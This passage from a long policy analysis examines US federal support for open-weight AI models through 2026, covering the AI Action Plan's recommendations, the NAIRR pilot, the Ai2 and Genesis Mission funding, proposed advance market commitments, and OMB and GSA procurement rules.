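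Individual lines of the plan are hard to trace to particular comments because respondents had to agree that the government could reuse their words without attribution. But CSET counts the promotion of open models among the popular requests that made it into the plan. The decision still surprised people. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration thought China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared.

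### The argument for open models

The White House released the 23-page plan on 23 July 2025. Its section on open models, "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", has two paragraphs of argument and five recommended actions. The AGORA database has a copy of the text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

The AI Action Plan first argues that open models help innovation, because startups can adapt them as they like without depending on a company that sells access to a closed model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped write the official comment from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), agreed in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. But he added that most startups were building on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, while larger companies were more hesitant about Chinese models. The innovation argument therefore supports open models in general,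 and the plan's case for American ones depends on the geopolitical argument that comes later.

The second reason is that many businesses and governments have sensitive data they cannot send to the vendor of a closed model. Although the AI Action Plan mentions governments here, it does not recommend that federal agencies use open models, as FedScoop noted.

Third, academic researchers often need a model's "weights and training data" for rigorous experiments. This is a good argument for fully open models but a weaker one for open-weight models, which may come without the training data. The Action Plan groups "open-source and open-weight" models together throughout the section, so a company that published only the weights would count as a success.

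The AI Action Plan's last reason for supporting open models is their "geostrategic value", since they could become the world's standard in some kinds of business and research. The plan therefore calls for the United States to have "leading open models founded on American values". Engineers in Brazil or Indonesia who learn on an American model will probably build their tools around it and may later prefer American chips and services. The argument about values is weaker, because a foreign ministry that downloads an American model can fine-tune it to repeat the ministry's own views, using much the same methods used to remove refusals.

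The most important sentence in the Action Plan for developers says that whether and how to release a model, open or closed, is "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. On its face, this rules out both pressuring closed developers to publish their models and requiring a license from those who want to. Lambert read it as an admission that Washington can do little to make the leading companies publish anything, and concluded that somebody would have to build organizations whose main business is releasing open models.

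The sentence has no legal force, however. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 overrode a developer's decision about how to release two closed models, and nothing in the plan prevented it.

### The five recommended actions

The first recommendation concerns the price of computing power. A company that wants a lot of it often has to sign a long contract with a giant cloud provider, which most academics and many startups cannot afford. The AI Action Plan suggests spot and forward markets like those for commodities. People could buy computing time for immediate use at the current price in a spot market, or agree on a price now for later use in a forward market. NIST, OSTP and the National Science Foundation's NAIRR pilot would work with industry to help such markets mature.

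Suppose a university group needs 1,000 AI chips for 60 days, or 1.44 million chip-hours. Lambert says that getting a low price on that many chips often takes a commitment of two or three years. At invented prices of $2 an hour on a three-year contract and $4 an hour on demand, the group must either commit to about $53 million or pay $5.8 million for only the hours it needs. If companies with long contracts could easily resell their unused hours, the group might pay closer to $2.9 million. A forward contract would also let it fix its price before its grant arrived.

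The federal government has not created either market. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the plan's recommendations as of 27 August 2026, found only private efforts. That month, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements for platforms that would treat computing infrastructure as an investment. These platforms may help chip owners raise money, but it is less clear that a small group renting chips would pay less.

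The second and third recommendations would expand NAIRR's shared pool of computing and data by having technology companies contribute more to it and setting up a lean permanent operation to run it.

The fourth is a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan from OSTP, to guide federal research spending. The National Science Foundation had already asked for public input on the strategic plan in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan came out, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). No finished strategic plan seems to have followed.

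The last recommendation tells NTIA to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. NTIA also ran the Biden administration's consultation on open weights, as the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* points out. Lambert found the idea unexpected but welcome. American companies publish few open models partly because they earn little from them, and more business users might change that. The recommendation would also be harder to carry out than the other actions, because a small company benefits from model weights only if it can find someone to run, adapt and secure the model, and meetings alone don't provide that help.

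There is little public sign that NTIA has started. OSTP's list of achievements, *Trump Administration Science & Technology Highlights* (White House, 2026), includes AI training for small businesses, but the Small Business Administration runs that training, which covers AI in general.

| Recommended action | Body named in the plan | Latest public status, to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the market for computing power | NIST, OSTP and the NAIRR pilot | No federal spot or forward market as of 27 August |
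| Give researchers more private-sector computing, models, data and software | NAIRR pilot | Under way, with more than 600 research teams supported |
| Build a lasting operation for NAIRR | None, though NSF runs the pilot | NSF sought an organization to run it in September 2025 |
| Publish a new national research plan | OSTP | Public input sought in April 2025, with no plan apparently published |
| Promote open models to small and medium-sized businesses | NTIA | No public activity apparent |

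Only the last of these five actions mentions open models. The other four would help almost anyone who does AI research, including people who never publish a model.

The section's record is somewhat worse than the whole plan's. The Wilson Center judged that the administration had finished the paperwork for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and was still working on nine. It could not verify progress on the other 33 from public sources.

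### Open models in the export program

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan came out, covering permits for data centers, political bias in the models that agencies buy, and exports of American AI. None was written to carry out the plan's section on open models, but the export order could affect them indirectly.

In that order, Executive Order 14320, Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of everything a foreign customer needs to run AI, and the government helps those it selects find financing and diplomatic support. The House committee's summary lists chips, cloud services, AI models and systems, security measures, and applications for particular uses as parts of a package. The summary does not distinguish between open and closed models, so a group could presumably offer either.

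An open model would be an odd thing to include in such a package, because the foreign customer can already download it for free and published weights do not need an export license. The Americans would be selling the chips, the installation and the support. The package could still appeal to a government that wants AI on its own soil and under its own control. Kratsios made this pitch to ministers at a 2025 meeting of Pacific Rim countries, and according to the Wilson Center, he linked open models to sovereignty, privacy and the freedom to customize. But the same customer could later load a Chinese open-weight model onto the American chips, which weakens the pitch.

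By 27 August 2026 Commerce had received 78 applications but had not named any priority packages. The Wilson Center also found no public financing commitment for a selected package. People outside the government therefore cannot yet tell how many proposals rely on open models.

### How sharp the break with Biden was

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models. Kratsios celebrated the release on social media, writing that a year earlier "policymakers in DC were debating a ban on open weight models", but that the Trump administration had changed course "from day one". Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* described the post as a sign that the administration opposed export controls on such models.

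NTIA considered bans and licenses for open-weight models in 2024, and some safety groups asked for restrictions. But the Commerce Department advised against restrictions for the time being in the NTIA report it published on 30 July 2024. In NTIA's announcement, Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, presented the report as a roadmap for "embracing openness". Biden's only export control on model weights, issued in January 2025, did not cover published weights.

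The administration did not set out its support for open models in detail until July 2025, six months after Trump took office, so "from day one" also gives it too much credit. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, but the order he signed three days later does not mention open models, and the request for comments in February had only three words about them.

The two documents compare as follows.

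| Question | NTIA's report, July 2024 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| May developers publish weights? | Yes, for now | Yes, the choice is theirs |
| Might the government restrict weights later? | Yes, if the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits | Not discussed |
| What should officials monitor? | Open and closed models, with indicators for each risk | Security risks of frontier models in general, and Chinese models |
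| Why are open models valuable? | Research, customization, competition and influence abroad | Much the same, with more weight on influence abroad |
| How should the government help? | Shared computing and other support | Shared computing, cheaper computing and adoption by small businesses |

Policy on whether developers may publish open-weight models hardly changed between the two administrations. Both also favored the same subsidy, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Lambert, who welcomed the plan, called the NTIA report "far more positive on open models" than Biden's executive order had been, but said it had much less power to set the agenda. The plan did carry more authority than the report, because Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio were announcing what the White House wanted.

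The larger change is that the Action Plan's section on open models does not name a single risk, whereas most of NTIA's report covered what could go wrong and how officials would notice. The Action Plan discusses security testing elsewhere, but does not connect it to the problem that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. The Trump administration could still restrict a dangerous open model, but without anything like NTIA's test, developers would have no published standard for predicting when it might do so.

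Trump's officials therefore have a better claim to have changed the government's attitude and priorities than to have rescued open models from a ban.

### Support without much money

Supporters think the government's attitude toward open models matters a lot. Daniel Castro, a technology policy analyst, told FedScoop that backing open models was the "right call" because it lowers the cost of entry for American developers and spreads American tools and standards abroad. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalizing open models would favor closed ones at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. Dille reported that the Business Software Alliance says open weights lower the cost of AI across many industries. The company-backed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* points to open-source software, which companies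 once resisted and which now runs most of the internet.

A clear statement from the White House can also influence companies' decisions without any government spending. A company's lawyers will worry less about publishing a model if senior officials have said in writing that the choice belongs to the company. OpenAI released its two models less than two weeks after the plan came out. The plan may have made the company more comfortable releasing them, but it cannot have caused the release, since training and testing such models takes months.

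Some critics see a contradiction in the plan. *Trump's AI plan says a lot about open source* (2025), a column on the site Jikguard, contrasts the plan's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance with its support for models that anyone in the world can download. The two are compatible if dominance means that most of the world uses American technology, but they conflict if it means having abilities that rivals lack, because rivals can download the models too. The administration seems to want both kinds of dominance and does not say in the plan which should take priority when a very capable model is ready for release.

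American companies also disagree about this. The Wilson Center describes Anthropic as an ardent opponent of open-source AI whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers open models inherently unsafe, and says that Nvidia and others formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in response. The Brookings commentary agrees with Nvidia that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones. Both camps have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips used to run open ones.

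The more practical complaint is that the plan offers open models very little. Its section on them sets no budget, deadlines or targets for the number or quality of models the country should produce. CSET notes that the plan only makes proposals, and that these are limited to what federal agencies can already do. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, suggested in 2023 that the government could create a market for open-source technology through its purchasing rules, but the plan leaves this out. Whitney McNamara of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies defended the omission to FedScoop, arguing that proprietary software is sometimes the better choice and that a national plan is a poor place to settle the matter.

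In the most specific version of this complaint, Lambert argued that NAIRR gives modest amounts of computing to many researchers, which helps them study models, but that training a leading model takes a large amount of computing in one place. Lambert was trying to get a fully open American model of that quality built within about 18 months, and feared that without one, academics would have plenty of chips but only outdated models to study.

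On 14 August 2025, three weeks after the plan's release, the National Science Foundation announced $152 million for Ai2 to build a fully open set of AI models for science. The foundation is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. Federal awards of that size take much longer than three weeks to arrange, so the plan can hardly have prompted this one. The government's share is about 1% of what Meta alone had planned to spend on AI chips in 2024.

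A year later, open models were less prominent in some of the administration's main statements. In January 2026, Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the three priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, does not mention open weights or open-source software. Its list of critical technologies has 14 areas, and the entry for AI includes "foundation models" without specifying how developers should release them.

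The list alone proves little, because open weights are a way of releasing a technology and the White House describes the subfields as examples. The absence of open models from the rest of the strategy is more significant. The strategy refers to the Action Plan and quotes Trump's wish for American technology and standards to "drive the world forward", which is close to the argument that open models have geostrategic value, but it does not make that argument. OSTP and the National Security Council still have to produce a more detailed AI plan, which could include open models again.

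## Federal research programs that build or support open models

The Action Plan included no dedicated budget for open models, so most federal help for them comes through research programs. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives researchers access to computing power through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and is helping fund a set of fully open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The Department of Energy is developing an open-weight model for science with Arcee AI, a San Francisco startup.

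### Computing time through NAIRR

NSF launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024, as Biden had ordered, and the Trump administration continued it. The pilot mostly distributes computing time and services provided by other organizations. By April 2025, 14 federal agencies and 26 companies and nonprofits were contributing, according to Antypas's *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025). The agencies offer time on supercomputers at universities and national laboratories, while the companies give cloud credits, software and access to models, including closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud company Voltage Park promised a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025).

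Companies contribute to the NAIRR pilot voluntarily, so they can stop. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause" in January 2026.

To apply, a researcher at an eligible American organization submits a proposal of under three pages, including a calculation of how much computing the project needs. Proposals go out for review in batches about once a month, and at least two reviewers assess each one. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful projects to machines. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. All applicants hear back within three months, and successful ones get access within another three weeks and can use it for a year. Someone who only wants to try a machine can get a decision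 within two weeks.

NAIRR requires researchers to make their results openly available, and open-source models are one of its focus areas. But it doesn't require them to train or publish a model, and many teams study or adapt existing ones. A group at the University of Utah, for example, studied how accurate and robust compressed language models are. Antypas also lists a separate NSF project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, that lets scientists probe and alter the internals of trillion-parameter models. This is possible only if the service's operator has the weights.

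The most detailed estimate of the computing involved is from 2024, when CSET calculated that NAIRR had granted projects about 3.3 million hours of machine time by the middle of the year. Excluding some hours not tied to a particular system, that came to 3.2 × 10^24 operations if every machine ran at full speed, or about 1.3 × 10^24 at a more realistic 40% of full speed. The lower figure is less than half of what DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, and NAIRR divided this computing among many projects. Most of the pilot's early capacity came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to shut down in October 2024. By January 2026, researchers could apply for time at five university centers with a combined 1,360 H100-generation chips, though other scientists also use those machines.

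NSF began looking for a permanent operator in September 2025. A year later it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). The two centers will build a single portal, coordinate the contributors and train users. By then the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states.

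The new center makes NAIRR more stable as an organization but doesn't add chips. The award covers management and support but not research or the purchase of infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, and $7 million a year would pay for little of either. NAIRR will still depend on what agencies and companies choose to lend. It also relies on ACCESS, which gives scientists time on some of the same machines. The future of ACCESS is uncertain because its NSF award ends in 2027, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

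### The award to the Allen Institute for AI

In August 2025, NSF took a more concentrated approach by funding a single organization, Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle that was already contributing to NAIRR. NSF and Nvidia each provided about half of the $152 million award.

Ai2 must make the models fully open, including the training data, so other researchers can do experiments that weights alone don't allow. For instance, they can check whether a test question was in the training data, or remove some of the data and train again to see what changes.

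Ai2 released its next major language model, Olmo 3, in November 2025, along with its data, code and intermediate versions. The award can have contributed little to it, since it had been made only three months earlier. Olmo 3 is also a general model, whereas the award is for scientific ones. Ai2 trained the larger version, which has 32 billion parameters, on nearly 6 trillion tokens. By the formula used earlier for Llama and DeepSeek, that took about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, roughly a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order.

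### The Genesis Mission and its open models

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Dario Gil, the under secretary for science, directs the work, which connects the department's 17 national laboratories with universities and companies.

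Open models are a small part of the Genesis Mission. On 8 October 2026 the Department of Energy gave $159 million to 12 projects on subjects such as fusion, particle accelerators and enzyme design (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). That brought the first year's total to 297 projects. The same day, the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion of this, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026).

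The laboratories will use both closed and open models. In May, Reflection AI, which wants to build the most advanced American open-weight models, agreed to supply models to the laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

The Department of Energy's own effort to produce open-weight models is the Genesis Open Models Initiative. In its 7 August 2026 announcement, the department asked outsiders to offer open-weight models, contribute scientific data or adapt the resulting models to particular fields. In early September the initiative's website listed one partner, Arcee, which had announced the first model, Genesis-Science-1, on 22 July.

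Arcee is paying for, or at least arranging, most of what a developer normally would. It wrote in *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) that it had secured the computing power and would train the model and prepare it for release. The department's scientists will choose problems, supply data and judge the results. The department's announcement doesn't mention any payment to Arcee. The department's main contribution may therefore be material that no company could buy, such as logs of failed simulations and decades-old Fortran code that researchers still depend on.

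| Feature | What the department and Arcee have announced |
|---|---|
| Size | About a trillion parameters |
| Basis | The next generation of Arcee's Trinity models |
| Planned uses | Modernizing old code, running simulations, analyzing experiments, materials science and energy research |
| What they will publish | The weights, a technical report, demonstrations and examples of the working environments |
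| License | None named |
| Release date | "Later this year", meaning 2026 |

The list of what they will publish does not include the training data, so this project is less open than Ai2's. The department asks for models with "transparent provenance", so the technical report may at least describe the data. Arcee AI released an earlier model, Trinity-Large-Thinking, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. A similar license for Genesis-Science-1 would let companies sell products built on it and let anyone redistribute the weights.

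The safety plans mostly concern how the laboratories will use the model. According to the Department of Energy, the model will run approved tools in a sandbox isolated from other systems, and people will approve decisions involving safety, security, publication and the use of resources. These controls are in the software around the model, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those controls.

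Neither the announcement nor the initiative's website describes tests for misuse before release. Before making a final selection, the department reviews proposed contributions for scientific fit, rights and handling, the readiness of experts and evaluations, and technical integration. Material from its laboratories must also pass a departmental release review before Arcee can use it, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026).

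That review should help keep restricted documents out of the training data. But a model can combine harmless documents into harmful advice that none of them contains, and the training material may include chemistry collections. Under NIST's draft guidance, Arcee would test the finished model with its refusals removed. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has many specialists who could help. It may have unannounced plans for such tests.

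The first contributors of tasks and examples for the later stages of training had until 14 September to deliver them, which left only about three and a half months to finish the model by the end of the year. By early December there was no public sign of a release.

### What the money would buy

The order's threshold of 10^26 operations is a convenient stand-in for a leading model. An H100 chip can perform about 7.5 × 10^14 operations per second, the figure implied by CSET's estimate. At 40% of that speed, and an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the cost of the final training run is:

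10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^14 operations per second × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 93 million chip-hours

93 million × $2 ≈ $185 million

The same method gives about $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek itself reported $5.6 million for that run, so the estimate is reasonable.

| Source of money | Operations it would buy if it all went on chips | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Arcee's 2025 models, $20 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11% |
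| NSF's share of the Ai2 award, $75 million | 4.1 × 10^25 | 41% |
| The whole Ai2 award, $152 million | 8.2 × 10^25 | 82% |
| Genesis awards of October 2026, $159 million | 8.6 × 10^25 | 86% |
| Company commitments to Genesis, $2.4 billion | 1.3 × 10^27 | 13 times |

The first figure is what Arcee spent on all its 2025 models, including salaries and data, according to Dina's *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (2026). The largest of those models has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. If Genesis-Science-1 had a trillion parameters and used the same proportion, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 3.9 × 10^24 operations and cost roughly $7 million. Its size therefore doesn't make it a leading model, and a startup can afford to train a model that large if it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token.

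These sums are further from frontier spending than they look. Ai2 has to pay researchers as well as train models, and the department divided its $159 million among 12 projects, or about $13 million each. The $2.4 billion is in tools and credits, presumably valued at the companies' own prices, and nobody has promised it to a single training run. A leading company also pays for many experiments and failed runs before the final one, then starts on the next model within months. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that the final run isn't the main obstacle to catching up.

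### Enough for science, too little for the frontier

These programs may be enough for much scientific work. A physicist who wants help repairing old code can use a model that is a year behind the best ones, especially if it is strong in physics and doesn't change between experiments. Fine-tuning is cheap, and Arcee has shown that a small company can train a large model for what it costs to equip a few laboratory buildings.

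*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI found none from academia. It also reports that the computing used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, a fixed amount of computing falls behind by a factor of about five each year. NSF's lessons from the pilot's first year included the possibility that researchers would need to form consortia for the largest projects.

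This matters for two of the Action Plan's aims. Safety researchers who can only study the internals of older models may miss problems that appear in more capable ones. And a foreign company choosing a free model for customer service or programming will compare Genesis-Science-1 with Qwen and Kimi, so even a good scientific model would do little to make American open models the world's standard.

### A promise to buy a leading open model

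Hedlin proposes to close the gap with an advance market commitment. The government would publish criteria for performance and safety, promise a sum to developers whose open-weight models met them, and pay only on delivery. It would take no shares in the companies. Donors used a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind to encourage companies to supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries.

The reasoning is that investors hesitate to fund a company that gives away its main product. Suppose the government offered $2 billion for an open model no more than six months behind the best closed ones. A developer that gave itself a one-in-four chance of winning could value the offer at $500 million, enough for two or three training runs of the size calculated above. If nobody succeeded, taxpayers would owe nothing. Under NAIRR and the Ai2 award, the government instead provides resources before it knows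 whether the work will succeed.

The commitment would work more like a prize than a vaccine purchase, because the first copy of a model's weights can supply the whole world, while a vaccine maker has to produce every dose. Its success would depend heavily on the criteria. Developers could tune their models to a fixed benchmark without making them more useful. If the criteria required safeguards to survive fine-tuning, the prize might go unclaimed, since no known method achieves that reliably. A weaker requirement could mean paying for models that companies would have released anyway.

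The safety criteria could still be the most valuable part. They would let officials influence an open model before its release without a new law. But officials would have to run their tests before the developer released the weights. If they waited until the model was public, a failed test would save the government money but could not undo the release of a dangerous model.

Hedlin also suggests that closed developers sell "distillation rights", which would let American open-weight companies legally train on their models' outputs. That could cut the cost of catching up, but a closed developer would probably charge a high price because it would be helping to create a free competitor to its own product.

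### Objections to public funding

One objection to federal subsidies is that private investors already fund open models. Arcee raised at least $150 million in September 2026 at a valuation of more than $1 billion, Dina reported, citing a source who spoke to Fortune. This weakens the case for subsidizing companies like Arcee. It matters less for leading models, because the whole amount would not cover one training run of 10^26 operations at the price assumed above.

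Scientists may worry more about what the money would otherwise pay for. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil rejected reports that the department was diverting research funds to Genesis. A purchase commitment would raise the same concern on a much larger scale, because Hedlin wants tens of billions of dollars and NSF's annual budget is about $9 billion.

Foreign rivals would also benefit from a publicly funded model, since they could download it for free. They would gain little from one no better than those Chinese companies already publish, so this isn't a strong reason to oppose Genesis-Science-1. Both this and the risk that criminals would remove the model's safeguards are better arguments against funding a model that leads the world. Hedlin responds that other countries will otherwise build on Chinese models that may be less safe. This is convincing if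 the American model is about as capable as the Chinese ones, but much less so if it gives attackers an ability they could not get elsewhere.

Nvidia's role raises a different concern. It is paying slightly more than half of the Ai2 award, has made the largest commitment to Genesis and, according to Dina, is buying Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Nvidia profits when more people run models on their own chips, so its interests mostly match the government's here, but they could differ over smaller models that need fewer chips or over whether to delay a release for further testing.

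## Open models in federal procurement and agency use

The government also influences open-weight models as a customer. Its purchasing terms could create a dependable market for these models or keep them out of agencies, but so far they have done neither. No federal rule requires agencies to favor open-weight models as such. The closest provisions are two footnotes, one that lets agencies give credit for open-source licenses and one that reduces the paperwork for using free models.

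### What the White House memoranda require

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda that direct how agencies use and buy AI. The memoranda apply to companies only through their federal contracts. A law review article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), calls them "intermediate instruments" because they turn general principles into procedures that officials can follow.

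Biden's OMB issued M-24-10, on using AI, in March 2024 and M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), in September. M-24-18's rules applied to solicitations from 23 March 2025, less than two weeks before Trump's OMB replaced both memoranda on 3 April. The replacements, M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on buying, kept much of their content. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the old and new memoranda both encourage agencies to reuse code and work with open-source software. OMB issued a fifth memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025.

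| Subject | Biden's memoranda, 2024 | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing agency code and models | M-24-10: share and publish, with exceptions | M-25-21: share within government, and publish where practicable | Not covered |
| Dependence on one vendor | M-24-18: seek portable data and models | M-25-22: much the same | Not covered |
| Testing before use | M-24-10: for AI that affects rights or safety | M-25-21: for "high-impact" AI. M-25-22: also test products before buying | Agencies may ask for vendors' bias tests |
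| Documentation | M-24-18: enough to assess the risks | M-25-21: an impact assessment. M-25-22: the vendor's testing procedures | Four minimum items from vendors |
| American products | No general preference | Both: use them as much as possible | Agencies may ask about training abroad |

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to share code they write or commission, including model weights, for any application in active use. It makes exceptions for legal restrictions, contracts, and identifiable risks to security, privacy, public safety or the agency's own work. If an agency fine-tuned an open-weight model on old disability claims, other agencies could ask for the weights, and the public might benefit from them too. But OMB warns that a model may reveal sensitive details of its training data, and the agency could not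 recall the weights after publishing them. The privacy exception would probably keep this model inside the government.

Open-weight models fit the rules on vendor dependence well. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells agencies to seek portable data and models, clear licenses and transparent prices. An agency that holds a model's weights can move them to another host. In a footnote, OMB lists open-source licensing among the vendor practices that agencies may, but need not, consider when comparing bids.

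The testing rules also suit open models. An agency must test AI under realistic conditions before using it as a principal basis for decisions in areas such as benefits or safety. If the agency cannot access the model, it may send questions to the vendor's service and study the answers. With open weights, the agency can examine and alter the model directly. It can also keep its test questions from the developer, which M-25-22 requires for independent evaluations.

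The preference for American products applies equally to open and closed models. It counts against models from the French company Mistral as well as Chinese models, which also face separate restrictions. M-25-22 does not specify how to treat an American company's fine-tuned version of a foreign model, although such products are common.

### Rules for vendors when there is no vendor

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) implements Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". Under the memo, contracts must require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

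None of this works for a model that an official downloads from a public website. OMB recognized this and, in a footnote, exempted models that agencies acquire under "a free, open-source license", but said agencies should set up procedures to check such models against the same principles before use. Identical weights therefore seem to be treated differently depending on how an agency gets them.

| How the agency gets the model | Who can accept contract terms | Treatment under M-26-04 |
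|---|---|---|
| Downloads it for free and runs it | Nobody | Exempt, with checks advised |
| Pays a contractor to install and adapt it | The contractor | Probably covered, including the contractor's changes |
| Buys access through a cloud company | The cloud company | Probably covered |

Read strictly, the footnote's exemption for open source would not cover Meta's Llama, the best-known American family of open-weight models. Meta publishes Llama under a license that restricts some uses, and the Open Source Initiative does not accept that license as open source. But the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other agencies, calls Llama open source, so most officials would probably apply the exemption anyway.

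In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticizes M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves. An agency that has a model's weights can run its own tests instead of relying on the vendor's, but it needs employees who can do this.

Several terms in M-25-22 are also written for hosted services. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to monitor performance, give notice of new features and restore an earlier version if an update performs badly. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot monitor or change an agency's own copy, so the agency needs no protection from unexpected updates.

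### How an agency adopts an open model

An agency that wants to summarize benefit claims with an open-weight model would start by comparing models on a sample of its own documents and checking each one's license, origin and hardware needs. It should then download the weights from the developer's official page and confirm that nobody has altered the file. It should also check the file's format, because some older formats for weights can carry hidden programs that run when someone opens the file.

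The agency next chooses where to run the model. Its own machines give it the most control, but it has to buy and maintain them. If it uses a commercial cloud, it will normally want one authorized under FedRAMP, the government's program for vetting the security of cloud services. Because the program assesses how providers protect their systems, authorization is little evidence that the model gives accurate answers.

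M-25-22 requires a senior official to grant an authorization to operate before an agency uses a system, wherever the model runs. The official reviews the whole system, including access controls, logs and the software that runs the model. The vendor can supply much of the evidence for a hosted product, but the agency or its contractor has to assemble it for a downloaded model.

A separate review covers what the AI will do. If the summaries will be a principal basis for granting or refusing benefits, the use is high-impact, and the agency must test the model and write an impact assessment. A small, temporary pilot approved by the agency's chief AI officer is exempt from these requirements, though the agency should still follow them where practicable.

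Once the system is running, the agency is responsible for updates. The model will behave consistently until someone changes it, which helps an office that must treat similar claims alike. But if the developer publishes a version with fewer errors, the agency has to learn of it, test it and install it. The agency also has to keep patching the surrounding software.

### Where agencies use open models

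GSA announced its arrangement with Meta on 22 September 2025 as part of OneGov, a program through which it negotiates with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. There was little to negotiate, because Llama was already free to download. According to GSA (2025), its role was to verify that Llama met federal requirements, so that each agency did not have to repeat the legal checks. The announcement did not give the number of agencies using the models.

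A month earlier, GSA had launched USAi, a platform where federal employees can try models from several companies, initially OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. USAi makes it easier to compare an open model with closed ones, but using a model through a shared website gives employees none of the control that comes from holding the weights.

Military use began earlier. MediaPost's *Meta's AI Models Now Eligible For Government-Wide Use* notes that a 2024 deal had already made Llama available to agencies and contractors working on national security. They needed Meta's permission because its usage policy prohibited military applications. Scale AI then fine-tuned Llama 3 to create Defense Llama, a version for tasks such as planning operations.

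The national laboratories are due to get open models from Reflection AI and Arcee. Closed developers can also let the government run their models on government machines without publishing the weights, as OpenAI agreed to do in January 2025 on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

The OMB memoranda mainly affect civilian offices and cover little of this military and laboratory work. They do not apply to national security systems, and M-25-21's definition of an agency excludes government laboratories run by contractors, including nearly all of the Energy Department's.

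### GSA's contract clause

In March 2026 GSA circulated a draft clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have been very hard to reconcile with open models. It would have prohibited any AI component that a foreign entity had made or controlled. AI software contains open-source parts from around the world, so even an American model could have violated the ban. The draft would also have placed duties on every "service provider", including any company that licensed a model without being party to the contract. For example, Meta could have had to send the government notices and protect its data because a contractor had downloaded Llama.

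GSA published a second draft on 17 June. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the draft allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source software, if they created no security risk or foreign control. Contractors still had to pass duties down to the model's developer or get a statement from someone with authority that the developer had met them.

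Nvidia, which publishes open models, argued that these duties would fall on publishers who could not comply and might never receive government data, and that their models would therefore be excluded from federal contracts. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports both objections. The contractors' association PSC (2026) also called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

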